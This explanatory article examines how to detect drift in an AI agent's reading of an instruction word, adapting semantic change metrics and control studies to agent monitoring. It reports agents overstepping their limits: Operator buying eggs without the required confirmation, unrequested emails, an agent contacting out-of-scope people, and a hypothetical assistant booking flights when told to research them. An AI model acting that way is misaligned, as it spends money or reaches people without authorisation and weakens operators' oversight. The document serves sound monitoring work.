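# Detecting shifts in how an AI agent interprets an instruction word

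## What can shift when the instruction stays the same

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a search service or an email account, reads the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes two layers of software around the model. A harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back, and a scaffold gives the model tools, memory and other services. People direct the agent with ordinary words such as "research", "clean up" or "escalate", usually without defining them, and the agent has to turn each word into particular actions.

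An agent's response can depend on a single verb. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, a user who asks Claude to "suggest some changes" to a function will sometimes get only suggestions, even if the user wanted the edits made. Asking Claude to "change this function" gets the edits made.

Suppose a company's travel assistant has a standing instruction to "research flights" for each employee's trip. In March it searches fares, compares them and returns a list. By June, under the same instruction, it picks a flight and pays for it. This hypothetical example comes from Nomotic's *Semantic Drift Detection*, the documentation of a monitoring product for agents. The closest real case is in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), in which a reporter asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser,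 to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking for the confirmation that OpenAI says a purchase requires. This shows that an agent can treat "find" as "buy", but not that its interpretation changed, because there is no earlier record of Operator handling the same request differently. More recent models still take unrequested actions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* mentions emails that nobody asked the model to draft, and recommends telling it to report its findings and stop.

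An *instruction word* is a word or short phrase in an agent's instructions that the agent must turn into action, here "research". The agent's *working interpretation* is the pattern of actions it takes on a given task because the instruction contains that word. *Specification drift* occurs when an agent's behaviour departs from its written instructions even though nobody has changed them.

Software engineers use "specification drift", or "spec–code drift", in a different sense, to mean a growing mismatch between a program and the document that describes it. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes how this usually happens. Developers change the code and put off updating the document, the tests still pass, and a coding agent that later relies on the outdated document produces work that does not fit the real system. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal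 and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, who described checking code against the specification mainly at the end of a change and seldom afterwards. This kind of drift involves an edit that comparing versions can reveal, whereas the flight example involves no edit.

A change in the text an agent receives can look like a change in how the agent interprets it. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that moved to a new development environment. Before any user had spoken to it, three of its six specified personas had been replaced by three unspecified ones. Someone observing only its behaviour might have blamed the agent's reading of its instructions. So the first check is whether the agent still receives the instructions as written.

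Two related terms are broader. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses "task drift" for an unauthorised change of the governing objective, as when an agent whose job is to read papers starts sending emails. It separates this from ordinary refinement, as when an agent fixing a login bug also updates a related security library. A test at the level of objectives could miss the flight case, because if the objective is to get an employee to a meeting, buying the ticket serves it well. The change is in the meaning of one word, which now covers paying for a flight as well as looking for one.

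Linguists have computational methods for measuring how word meanings change, called *semantic change detection*. No published study appears to have validated any of them on the instruction words of a deployed agent, so it is an open question whether they could have detected the difference between March and June.

### Why the instruction text scores zero

Semantic change detection rests on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a language model computes for a piece of text. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, where words with similar uses have arrows pointing in similar directions. The standard comparison looks at the angle between two arrows, with formulas that *A Wind of Change* (2019) sets out for word change:

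cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (√(x · x) √(y · y))

cosine distance = 1 − cos(x, y)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. Two arrows in the same direction have a cosine of 1 and so a distance of 0, while arrows at right angles have a distance of 1. The arrows (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, and their distance is about 0.29.

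The older procedure, in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016), gives a word one vector per historical period, aligns the periods to make the vectors comparable, and takes the cosine distance between them. Most current work represents each occurrence of the word separately. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) extracts every sentence containing the target word from an earlier and a later collection of texts, computes one embedding per occurrence, and compares the two resulting sets.

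For the travel assistant, the earlier collection is the instruction from March and the later one is the instruction from June. Both contain the same sentence, which the encoder turns into the same vector, so the angle and the score are zero whether the assistant lists flights or buys them. If "research" occurs in several sentences of the instruction, a measure that compares every use with every other use will return a positive number, but that number will be the same whatever the assistant does.

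Taking the vector from inside the agent's own model does not help much either. In most current language models, a word's internal representation depends only on the text before it, so an instruction at the start of a session keeps the same representation no matter how much text follows it.

Historical texts are evidence of changes in word usage because the people who wrote them are the ones whose usage changed. A person wrote the assistant's instruction, but it is the agent's interpretation that may have changed, so the data have to come from the agent.

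### Three records from the agent

The material most familiar to a linguist would be *the agent's own uses of the word* in its plans, notes and reports. In March "research" might appear near "compared" and "options", and in June near "reserved" and "confirmation number". This record can be written as p(u | w), the probability that the agent surrounds the word w with the context u, estimated once for each period. *Can Word Sense Distribution Detect Semantic Changes of Words?* (2023) treats historical change in nearly the same way. It estimates how a word's uses divide among its senses in each of two collections of texts, then computes a distance between the two distributions. The existing metrics would run on an agent's reports without modification. However, an agent may rarely write the word, and if it copies its instruction into every plan, the identical copies push the change score towards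 zero.

One can also *ask the agent for a definition* at intervals, with a question such as "What does 'research' require here?" This gives p(d | w), the probability of each definition d given the word w. The question is quick to ask and easy to repeat, but it puts the agent in an unusual situation because it has no task to carry out, such as finding a flight or charging a card.

The remaining record is *what the agent does*, given by p(a | w, x), the probability of an action a given the word w and the task x. This is the working interpretation itself. The other two records are evidence about it only to the extent that they change when it changes, and there is some reason to doubt that they follow it closely.

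Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after an activity such as debating or reading. They measured stated belief as a choice between two opposed statements, and behaviour through tasks in which the model's choice of action implied a stance, which another model identified. After GPT-5 did web research on political subjects, its stated beliefs shifted by 1.7% and its behaviour by 9.9%. After debates on moral dilemmas and safety questions, stated beliefs shifted more than behaviour, by 54.7% compared with 40.6%. When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, stated beliefs moved early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew. The study tested opinions on politics and ethics rather than interpretations of instruction words, and the two measures differ in format and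 probably in noise, so some of the gap may be an artefact. Still, an assistant could keep defining "research" as gathering information even after it has started buying tickets when told to research.

The action record is also hard to interpret, because the failure rate depends on which actions are counted. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent chose whom to contact while it received messages pressing it to reach more people. All fifteen runs produced at least one database query that dropped an authorised restriction, but only two went on to contact anyone outside the permitted group. The failure rate would be 100% if queries were counted and 13% if only completed actions were. With a longer series of messages, the agent contacted out-of-scope people in four of fifteen runs when the instructions stated the purpose precisely. When they stated it vaguely, the agent had more to interpret,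 interpreted it broadly, and contacted out-of-scope people in thirteen of fifteen runs. The model, data and pressure were the same in both cases.

For the travel assistant, someone has to decide whether a held fare or a half-completed payment form counts as booking. Nomotic points out that an agent that searches and an agent that buys may both show up as reads and writes to the same services. If the action labels don't separate a search from a purchase, no comparison of distributions will detect the difference, including the drift score Nomotic computes for "research".

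### Different tasks or a different response

Suppose the log shows that the share of tasks booked under "research" rose from about 5% in March to about 20% in June. The assistant's working interpretation may have shifted, or the assistant may have been getting different work.

Machine learning has standard terms for this. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and desired outputs changes. The flight example differs from concept drift, in which the model fails to follow a change in the right answer, because the agent's response changed while the right answer, which is what the company meant by "research", stayed the same.

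The overall rate of an action under a word combines the task mix with the response to each kind of task:

p(a | w) = Σₓ p(x | w) · p(a | w, x)

In an invented example, the assistant books a flight in 1% of open enquiries and in 40% of requests where the employee has already chosen a flight and approved the cost. In March, 90% of tasks are open enquiries, so the overall booking rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. By June, the two kinds of task are equally common and the rate is 20.5%. The rate has roughly quadrupled because the mix of tasks changed, even though the assistant treats each kind of task as it did before.

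The overall rate can also stay nearly the same when the agent's interpretation has shifted. If by June all the tasks were open enquiries, and the assistant now booked 5% of them, the overall rate would be 5.0%, almost the March figure, although the booking rate for open enquiries had changed fivefold. Only a change in p(a | w, x), for the same word and the same kind of task, is a shift in working interpretation. The agent's reports also depend on the mix of tasks, so a quarter full of conference travel will change the words around "research" even if the agent interprets the word as before.

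### How the response can change without retraining

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed while an agent runs, and *Agent Drift* (2026) notes that drift occurs without any update to them. A model with fixed weights always responds in the same way to the same complete input, so if the session history counts as input, the model has not shifted. But the company wrote the instruction for an agent, which includes its history, memory and tools, and the agent can shift as these change. Geng and colleagues come closest to formalizing this. They compare p(a | x, ∅), the action a model takes on a query with nothing before it, with p(a | x, c), the action it takes on the same query once context c has built up. Adding the instruction word to both sides gives the quantity of interest here.

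Accumulated context can therefore change how an agent interprets an instruction. In the same experiments, reading on political topics shifted Grok 4's stated beliefs by 27.2% and its behaviour by 23.3%, without anyone arguing with it. Similarly, after a long session in which employees approve one booking after another, the travel assistant might come to treat an approved purchase as the normal end of a search. Other agents can also contribute. Reid and colleagues warn that agents which keep adapting to one another may move the "working interpretation of a task specification" away from what the person in charge intended, and they advise defining key terms explicitly in the prompt.

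Memory can carry a shift from one session to the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes what it calls semantic drift, a change in the content of the agent's memory, mainly to repeated summarising that loses detail each time. After a few rounds, a note that one employee was happy to have a seat reserved could become a note that employees want seats reserved. The agent would then interpret the same instruction, "research flights", alongside a different record of what people like.

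A provider may also replace the model between runs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results, because the new model took literally some instructions that earlier models had interpreted loosely or partly skipped. Such a shift can bring behaviour closer to the written words, but an operator who had tuned a prompt to the looser reading would still notice it.

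Finally, the tools can change. Arize's *What Is Agent Drift?*, a vendor's glossary entry, lists the tools registered in an agent's context among the things that alter its behaviour while the operator's own code stays the same. This kind of change is hard to classify because new behaviour may not reflect a new interpretation. An assistant that has no means of payment will make no bookings however it interprets "research", and if the company connects a payment service in May, bookings may appear in June simply because they have become possible. A fair comparison would give the agent the same tools on both dates. In the egg case, the reporter had logged Operator in to grocery services that held saved credit cards. Without those cards, Operator would probably have stopped at the checkout page, even with the same misreading.

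## Benchmark studies of word change: the metrics and their accuracy

Of the three records an agent leaves, its own uses of an instruction word are the most like the texts that linguists study. Whether we can trust a score computed from those uses depends first on how well the metrics perform on historical texts, where human readers have judged how much each word changed.

### Where the right answers come from

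Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are shared tests with answers worked out in advance. The most influential benchmark for word change comes from a competition that 33 teams entered, described in *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020). For each of four languages (English, German, Latin and Swedish), the organisers assembled two collections of texts from different periods. The English collections cover 1810–1860 and 1960–2010 and hold between six and seven million words each. The organisers then chose target words, 37 in English and between 31 and 48 in each of the other languages. They used historical dictionaries to find candidates that had gained or lost a sense, and for each one they looked for a stable word of the same part of speech whose frequency had developed in a similar way.

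In the three modern languages they drew up to 100 uses of each target word from each period. Annotators read the uses in pairs and rated how closely the two meanings were related, from 1 for unrelated to 4 for identical. An algorithm then sorted the uses into clusters, so that pairs rated 3 or 4 mostly ended up together and pairs rated 1 or 2 mostly ended up apart. The organisers treated each cluster as one sense and counted how many uses from each period fell into it. This gives two lists of proportions, P for the earlier period and Q for the later one, and the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) measures how different they are:

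JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2, where H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is the entropy, which is 0 when all uses share one sense and grows as they spread over more senses. The gold score, which competing systems had to reproduce, is the square root of the JSD and runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (total change). The exercise took roughly 100,000 judgments and 1,000 hours of work in total.

Swedish *ledning* gained a sense that accounts for 14 of the 72 later uses and none of the 62 earlier ones. Its gold score is only 0.34, because most uses stayed in the old main sense. German *Eintagsfliege*, which means "mayfly" or, figuratively, "passing fad", neither gained nor lost a sense. But the word scores 0.66, because one of its two main senses grew from 12 of 58 uses to 85 of 93. The travel assistant could follow either pattern. Booking a flight in response to "research" in June is a new use if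 the assistant never did so in March. If it sometimes did so in March and usually does in June, only the proportions have changed.

The competition had a subtask for each pattern. In one, systems decided whether each word had gained or lost a sense. For the modern languages, a sense counted as new if it had at most two uses in the earlier sample and at least five in the later one. In the other subtask, systems ranked the words by degree of change, and the organisers compared each ranking with the gold ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree exactly, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

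The gold scores are open to dispute. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluator* that the scores depend on the clustering and the thresholds as well as on the texts. *Seminar* ranks only 39th for change among the 48 German words, yet they found strong evidence that it moved from meaning a university department to meaning a course. They also found errors in the prepared texts. For example, the English data list *landing* as the noun *land* in a sentence about sailors who go round an island "without landing". A similar confusion could affect an agent's logs. "Research" is a verb in the travel assistant's instruction but may often be a noun in its reports. A shift from one to the other would raise a change score even if the assistant kept behaving the same way.

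### From one vector per period to one vector per use

The best systems in 2020 still used the older procedure, which gives each word one vector per period. The system described in *UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues, 2020) won the yes/no subtask this way. Training separate vectors for each period takes a lot of text. The smallest collection in the competition, the earlier Latin one, had 1.7 million words, and a month of a travel assistant's reports may contain far fewer.

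Usage embeddings avoid the problem because the encoder (the model that computes them) has already learned from other texts. *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations* (Giulianelli, Del Tredici and Fernández, 2020) used BERT, an early language model, to compute a usage embedding for every occurrence of a word. Systems of this type did poorly in the competition. The best averaged 0.374 on the ranking subtask, against 0.527 for the best system with one vector per period.

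Results improved a lot once researchers trained encoders to tell senses apart using the word-in-context task, in which a model reads two sentences containing the same word and decides whether it has the same meaning in both. Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues (2023), in *XL-LEXEME*, trained an encoder on such pairs, with the target word marked in each sentence. Periti and Tahmasebi (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, compared encoders under equal conditions in eight languages. When change was measured by the average distance between earlier and later uses, XL-LEXEME reached a mean rank correlation of 0.751, compared with 0.449 for BERT and 0.316 for XLM-R, the type of general-purpose model from which XL-LEXEME was built.

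XL-LEXEME is much less dependable on a single pair of sentences. *A Semantic Distance Metric Learning approach for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2024) reports accuracies of 58% to 78% for the model on several word-in-context test sets, where guessing would get 50%. A benchmark score averages over as many as 10,000 pairs per word, so many of the errors cancel. An agent that writes "research" five times a month provides only 25 pairs for comparing one month with the next, all made from the same ten sentences, so fewer errors would cancel.

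Some newer encoders slightly outperform XL-LEXEME. The models in *CALE* (2025), trained to detect whether words in context express the same concept, score a few points higher on tests of word meaning. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) reports that an encoder trained only on English pairs scored 0.772 on the English benchmark, compared with 0.757 for XL-LEXEME. An operator whose agent works in English therefore doesn't need a multilingual encoder.

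Sense training may be unsuitable for this use, though. An annotator comparing "I researched flights and listed three options" with "I researched flights and booked the cheapest" might well rate the pair 3 or 4, since "researched" means much the same in both and only what follows differs. An encoder trained on such ratings will place the two uses close together, and the change score will stay low. A general encoder keeps more of the surrounding context and might separate them, but it would also respond to a new destination or airline. The benchmark's senses are too coarse to show which kind of encoder would work better here.

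One alternative is to measure change along named features. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (Oda, Takamura and colleagues, 2025) converts ordinary BERT embeddings into 65 features such as Motion, Harm and Pleasant. The method reached 0.667 on the English benchmark without any sense training. The features also indicate what changed in a word's meaning. For example, *terrific* rose on Pleasant and Happy and fell on Harm and Fearful. The travel assistant's operator would learn more from a feature for how strongly a use of the word implies spending money than from a distance alone.

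### Five ways to compare two sets of uses

Let A be the usage embeddings of a word from the earlier period and B those from the later one, with |A| and |B| uses in them, and let δ be the cosine distance. *Average pairwise distance* (APD) is the mean distance between every earlier use and every later use:

APD(A, B) = (1 / (|A| |B|)) Σₐ Σ_b δ(a, b)

*Prototype distance* (PRT) first averages the embeddings within each period, then takes a single distance:

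PRT(A, B) = δ(μ(A), μ(B)), where μ(A) = (1 / |A|) Σₐ a

To apply JSD, one pools the uses from both periods, clusters them algorithmically, and computes the divergence between the periods' shares of each cluster. The formula printed in Giulianelli and colleagues' paper has the wrong sign on one entropy and needs correcting before use. Because JSD requires only two lists of proportions, it works just as well on shares of actions, without clustering embeddings.

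Goworek and Dubossarsky introduced two further metrics, which look for a counterpart to each use. *Average minimum distance* (AMD) takes the distance from each use to the nearest use in the other period:

AMD(A → B) = (1 / |A|) Σₐ min_b δ(a, b)

AMD(A, B) = (AMD(A → B) + AMD(B → A)) / 2

Under AMD, one unusual March report can be the nearest neighbour of dozens of June reports. The symmetric variant, SAMD, prevents this by pairing uses one to one. It draws equal numbers of uses from both periods, pairs the two closest uses from different periods, removes them, and repeats until none are left. The score is the mean distance within the pairs.

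The metrics can disagree sharply, as an idealised example shows. Suppose that all uses in the same sense have identical embeddings, that the clustering recovers the senses perfectly, and that both periods have the same number of uses. The senses are at distance 1 from each other, except in the second row.

| What happens between the periods | APD | PRT | JSD | AMD | SAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
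| Nothing: uses split evenly between two senses in both periods | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All uses move to another sense at distance 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A new sense takes 5% of uses | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| A new sense takes half of the uses | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Two senses go from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80% | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.60 |

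In the first row, a random earlier use and a random later use have the same sense half the time (distance 0) and different senses half the time (distance 1), so APD is 0.5 even though the word hasn't changed. The word in the second row has changed completely, but its APD is only 0.4. An agent's notes could easily contain a word like the first, for instance if "research" sometimes means the activity and sometimes the resulting document.

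APD goes wrong here because it mixes the movement between the periods with the spread inside each one, but the spread is easy to subtract. Scale every embedding to length 1, which leaves all cosine distances as they were. The distance between two uses is then 1 − a · b, and averaging over all pairs gives

APD(A, B) = 1 − μ(A) · μ(B)

Let W(A) be the same average taken within one period, over all pairs of uses in A, including each use paired with itself. By the same step, W(A) = 1 − μ(A) · μ(A). It follows that

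2 APD(A, B) − W(A) − W(B) = μ(A) · μ(A) + μ(B) · μ(B) − 2 μ(A) · μ(B) = ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖²

which is the squared straight-line distance between the two averages. For the unchanged word this comes to 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For the word that moved it comes to 2 × 0.4 − 0 − 0 = 0.8, so the two are now in the right order. With few uses, the self-pairs make W too small and push the score of an unchanged word above zero. Leaving them out removes this bias on average, although single scores can then fall slightly below zero.

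The corrected score depends on the same two averages as PRT, but also on their lengths, which are shorter when the uses are scattered. Suppose all uses point in one direction in March, and in June half lie 45 degrees to one side of it and half 45 degrees to the other. The two averages point the same way, so PRT is 0. But the average has a length of 1 in March and only 0.71 in June, so the corrected score is (1 − 0.71)², or about 0.09. Both measures are 0 when two different mixtures of uses have exactly the same average.

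### How well the metrics do

Goworek and Dubossarsky tested four of the metrics (all but JSD) in seven languages with several encoders. With XL-LEXEME, the average rank correlation was 0.635 for APD and 0.643 for PRT. The best result, 0.694, came from SAMD after principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the many numbers in each embedding with a few that capture most of the variation among a word's uses. The gap was larger with general multilingual encoders, where SAMD and AMD after PCA reached about 0.52 and APD and PRT on the full embeddings reached about 0.35.

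PRT combined with PCA gave correlations close to zero. Goworek and Dubossarsky leave the cause open, but it may be PCA's centering step, which normally subtracts the average embedding of all uses, pooled across both periods, from each embedding. Afterwards the two periods' averages point in exactly opposite directions, so the cosine distance between them is always 2, however far the word has moved. The straight-line distance between the averages is a better measure for embeddings reduced this way because it still varies with the size of the shift.

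Periti and Tahmasebi also used XL-LEXEME but found the opposite order for the two older metrics, with APD averaging 0.751 and PRT 0.693. These averages are not directly comparable with the newer ones because they include Russian, where APD scored about 0.8, and give more weight to languages with more target words.

JSD over automatic clusters scored far lower in their comparison, at 0.223. The clustering seems to be the weak point. In a further test, they had XL-LEXEME score the same sentence pairs that the human annotators had judged, and clustered the uses with the algorithm used to produce the gold scores. They then computed the change from JSD for most of the languages, and the overall average rose to 0.754. Using the benchmark's own algorithm may account for part of that gain. GPT-4 judged the pairs about as well as XL-LEXEME, and the resulting English rankings scored 0.818 and 0.801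 respectively. A general language model also has the practical advantage that an operator can tell it which distinction matters, such as the one between finding a flight and paying for it.

The best metric also varies from one word list to another. Kutuzov and Giulianelli (2020), in *UiO-UvA at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, applied both older metrics, APD and PRT, to embeddings from the same type of encoder. On English, APD scored 0.605 and PRT 0.254. On German, APD scored 0.560 and PRT 0.740. PRT did better where the gold scores were spread evenly and APD where they were skewed, but they could not explain this pattern. They reached an average of 0.618 by using the gold scores to choose the best combination of encoder and metric for each language. An operator has no gold scores for an agent's instruction words, so they cannot choose a metric this way.

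Small differences between these figures mean little, since each language contributes only a few dozen words. Phan-Tat and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a correlation r over n words by converting it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

On the 37 English words, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.71, and XL-LEXEME's correlation of 0.757 has one of about 0.57 to 0.87. This evidence is strong enough to prefer a sense-trained encoder to one without that training for historical texts, but not to choose between APD, PRT and SAMD.

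### Which metric for which shift

Operators can better choose a metric by the kind of shift they want to detect. The first kind is a rare new use, such as when the assistant starts to book flights in one research task out of twenty. PRT barely changes, as the third row of the table shows. APD rises by about 0.05, which is easy to overlook because real uses are never identical, so APD is already well above zero. Giulianelli and colleagues found the same problem with *curtain*, whose political sense (as in "iron curtain") was infrequent. APD gave the word a rather low score, while JSD picked up the new sense. JSD missed the new sense of *address*, which APD detected, because the clustering had grouped "network address" with an older use meaning a person's manner.

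The one-directional form of AMD suits a rare new use better. When a new use appears in June, the average distance from each June use to its nearest March use rises, while the average distance from March uses to their nearest June uses stays low. Goworek and Dubossarsky used this asymmetry to find broadening in *record* and *graft* and narrowing in *plane* and *head*. An operator can also look at the individual distances before averaging them, and read the June reports farthest from any March report. If the assistant has begun to book flights, some of those reports should mention a booking.

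AMD is a poor choice when only the proportions of the senses change. If the assistant booked in 20% of research tasks in March and in 80% in June, every June report has a close counterpart in March, and AMD stays near zero. SAMD, PRT and the corrected APD respond both to this kind of change and to one in which nearly every use changes at once, as might happen when the provider replaces the model. JSD also responds to both, but it does not measure how far apart the senses are. A switch from comparing fares to comparing fares and hotels would count as much as a switch from comparing to buying, provided the clustering separated the senses in each case.

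Giulianelli and colleagues propose the difference in entropy, H(Q) − H(P), as a measure of broadening, which here means that the assistant keeps its old use of the word and adds others. The difference is positive when uses spread over more senses and negative when they concentrate in fewer. It correctly marked *coach* as narrowing, but it fails when one use dies out while another appears. *Tenure* lost its sense of holding landed property, yet the difference was still positive because a new use had emerged.

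*Quantifying Lexical Semantic Shift via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Kishino, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2024) separates the size of a change from its direction. Its method matches earlier uses to later ones at the lowest total distance, roughly as SAMD does, but it can leave some uses partly unmatched for a penalty. Later uses without enough earlier matches belong to senses that have grown, and earlier uses without enough later matches belong to senses that have shrunk. For *record*, uses about music and sporting achievements scored highest. On 46 English words, the method ranked words by size of change nearly as well as APD (0.69 against 0.71), and it correlated at 0.55 with the gold measure of broadening or narrowing. Its scores for individual uses reached only 0.46, so they can help an operator decide which reports to read first but are too rough to act on alone.

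### Ranking many words or judging one

All these correlations measure how well a method ranks dozens of words. The travel assistant's operator has one word, "research", and must decide in June whether something has gone wrong. Even a perfect ranking method would not settle this. Adding 0.2 to every score would leave the order and the correlation unchanged, but a word that had scored 0.2 would now score 0.4 and trigger an alarm set at 0.3.

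The yes/no subtask is closer to the operator's problem, and systems did not do very well on it. The winning system was right for 68.7% of words on average, while always answering "no change" would have been right for 57.6%. Schlechtweg and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.22 between the teams' places in the yes/no and ranking subtasks, so a team's ranking performance was a poor guide to how well it did on the yes/no subtask. The team Life-Language, for example, came second in the yes/no subtask with 68.6% but scored just 0.218 on the ranking.

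Several leading teams also chose their cut-offs in ways that an operator could not safely copy. Pražák and colleagues labelled every word scoring above the list's average as changed. Another team fitted a curve to the scores and put the cut-off at its 75th percentile. These rules are reasonable for a list in which the organisers deliberately included many changed words. They would still flag some words if applied to twenty instruction words from an agent that had not shifted at all. The operator needs a separate control measurement to find out how high the score for "research" goes when nothing has changed.

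The benchmark also compares two periods fixed in advance, whereas an operator does not know when a shift will begin. Giulianelli and colleagues handled several periods by comparing each decade with the next and keeping the largest score. This score agreed with human ratings better than the mean did, but the correlation was still under 0.3. The largest score also shows when the strongest shift occurred. For an agent, a jump in the week of a model update would point to the update, while a slow rise might point to accumulating memory. But the more weeks an operator compares, the higher the largest score will tend to be by chance. Comparing only the first and last periods avoids this problem but can miss gradual stages and temporary reversals, as Phan-Tat and colleagues note. For example, an assistant that booked flights throughout April and then stopped would look unchanged if March were compared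 with June.

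## Control studies: how much measured change is not a change in meaning

Researchers who work on historical texts have built collections in which no word can have changed its meaning, then measured how high change scores go in them.

### Change scores where nothing changed

In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) took five-word snippets of English fiction from Google Books, ten million for each year from 1900 to 1999, and grouped them by decade. They made a control collection by randomly reassigning the snippets to decades, so that each "decade" held an even mixture of all ten. The control had the same size and vocabulary as the original, but a word's uses no longer differed systematically between decades. For a second control, they drew 30 random samples of snippets from 1999 alone.

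The measure of change was the cosine distance between a word's vectors in consecutive decades. Shuffling lowered the average distance, as it should, but the average stayed clearly above zero.

Dubossarsky and colleagues then used the shuffled texts to check three proposed laws of semantic change. The 2016 paper *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* had proposed two of them, that frequent words change more slowly and that words with more senses change faster. The third, from Dubossarsky's own earlier work, was that words typical of their category, as "robin" is of birds, change more slowly. The correlation between a word's frequency and its change score was −0.748 in the genuine texts and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. A regression on frequency explained 67% of the variation in genuine scores and 56% in shuffled scores, and adding the number of senses raised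 these figures only to 68% and 60%. A regression on frequency and typicality explained 65% and 60%. They concluded that the effects might be real but were far smaller than earlier work had claimed.

The size of the artefact depended on how the vectors were built. In the 1999 samples, measured change correlated with word frequency at −0.915 when the vectors were raw counts of neighbouring words. Weighting the counts by how far they exceeded chance weakened the correlation to −0.295. Compressing the weighted counts to 300 numbers per word, a routine step, strengthened it again to −0.793, because compression distorted rare words more than common ones.

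They also proved that a positive score is unavoidable. Let x and y be vectors of length 1 for the same word, computed from two independent samples of the same texts, and let μ be their expected value. Then

E[1 − x · y] = 1 − μ · μ = Σᵢ Var(xᵢ)

The expected cosine distance equals the total sampling variance, which is zero only if every sample gives exactly the same vector.

The same reasoning applies to usage embeddings and shows how *sample size* affects a score. Let s = 1 − μ · μ be the expected distance between two random uses of an unchanged word. If the operator averages m uses from March and n from June, the expected squared distance between the two averages is

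s (1/m + 1/n)

With s = 0.4, this comes to 0.008 for 100 uses in each month and 0.16 for five. A month with few uses from the travel assistant would therefore appear to show a change in meaning. PRT, which compares the same two averages, also rises as the samples shrink. APD's expected value stays the same, but individual scores vary more. The simplest precaution is to draw the same number of uses from every month and use samples of that size for the control too.

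### How much of the frequency effect is real

*Word Embeddings* (Rettenmeier, 2020), a master's thesis at Heidelberg University, challenged the conclusion about frequency. Training word vectors involves chance, so two runs on the same text produce different vectors, and this noise could hide a real effect. Rettenmeier trained 32 models for each of 20 decades of American English, then aligned and averaged them. For the control, Rettenmeier pooled the same texts and split them at random into 20 batches. The table gives the share of variation in change scores that frequency explained for each of three training methods.

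| Method | One run, genuine texts | One run, control | Average of 32, genuine texts | Average of 32, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 30% | 7% | 31% | 0% |
| GloVe | 61% | 45% | 62% | 25% |
| fastText | 20% | 11% | 35% | 8% |

After averaging, frequency explained 27 to 37 percentage points more in the genuine texts than in the control, and Rettenmeier took this as confirmation that rare words change faster. This does not clearly rebut the 2017 study, because averaging cannot fully explain why the results differ. Even a single run of word2vec left a gap of 23 points, compared with 11 in the 2017 study. The two studies also used different texts and vectors, and Rettenmeier included only words that occurred at least 500 times in both of the decades compared. Frequency probably has some real effect on how fast words change, but the size of the effect depends on the method, and with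 GloVe the control still showed a sizeable effect.

An operator who takes usage embeddings from a fixed encoder avoids the noise of repeated training and doesn't need to align separate sets of vectors. Alignment is a serious source of error. In *Time-Out*, Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) estimated true change by subtracting the score in shuffled texts from the score in genuine texts. The difference was 0.033 for the standard method with alignment, and 0.059 when they trained one model on all the texts, labelling each target word with its decade.

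In their second experiment, the researchers created changes of known size. They split modern texts at random into seven artificial periods and gradually gave each test word the contexts of another word, so that "maker", for example, also appeared in sentences written with "creator". Each test word had a control word that became more frequent at the same rate, but only in its own contexts. Four of the six comparisons between neighbouring periods involved new contexts, and the researchers classed a word as changed if its largest score fell in one of those four. The aligned method correctly classed 37% of the control words as unchanged, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Without alignment, the figure was 57%.

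In an agent's logs, word frequency depends on workload and on how much the agent writes. If the company gives the assistant twice as many trips to handle, or a new model writes longer reports, "research" will occur more often even if the assistant still takes it to mean the same thing. Frequency also distorts comparisons between words. If an operator ranks twenty instruction words by change score, "escalate" may come out on top because the agent seldom writes it. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) trained word vectors on a copy of Wikipedia with all its words in random order. A word's neighbours then carried no information about its meaning, but the similarity between word vectors still depended on the words' frequencies. Researchers still use shuffled text as a control for frequency, for example in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026).

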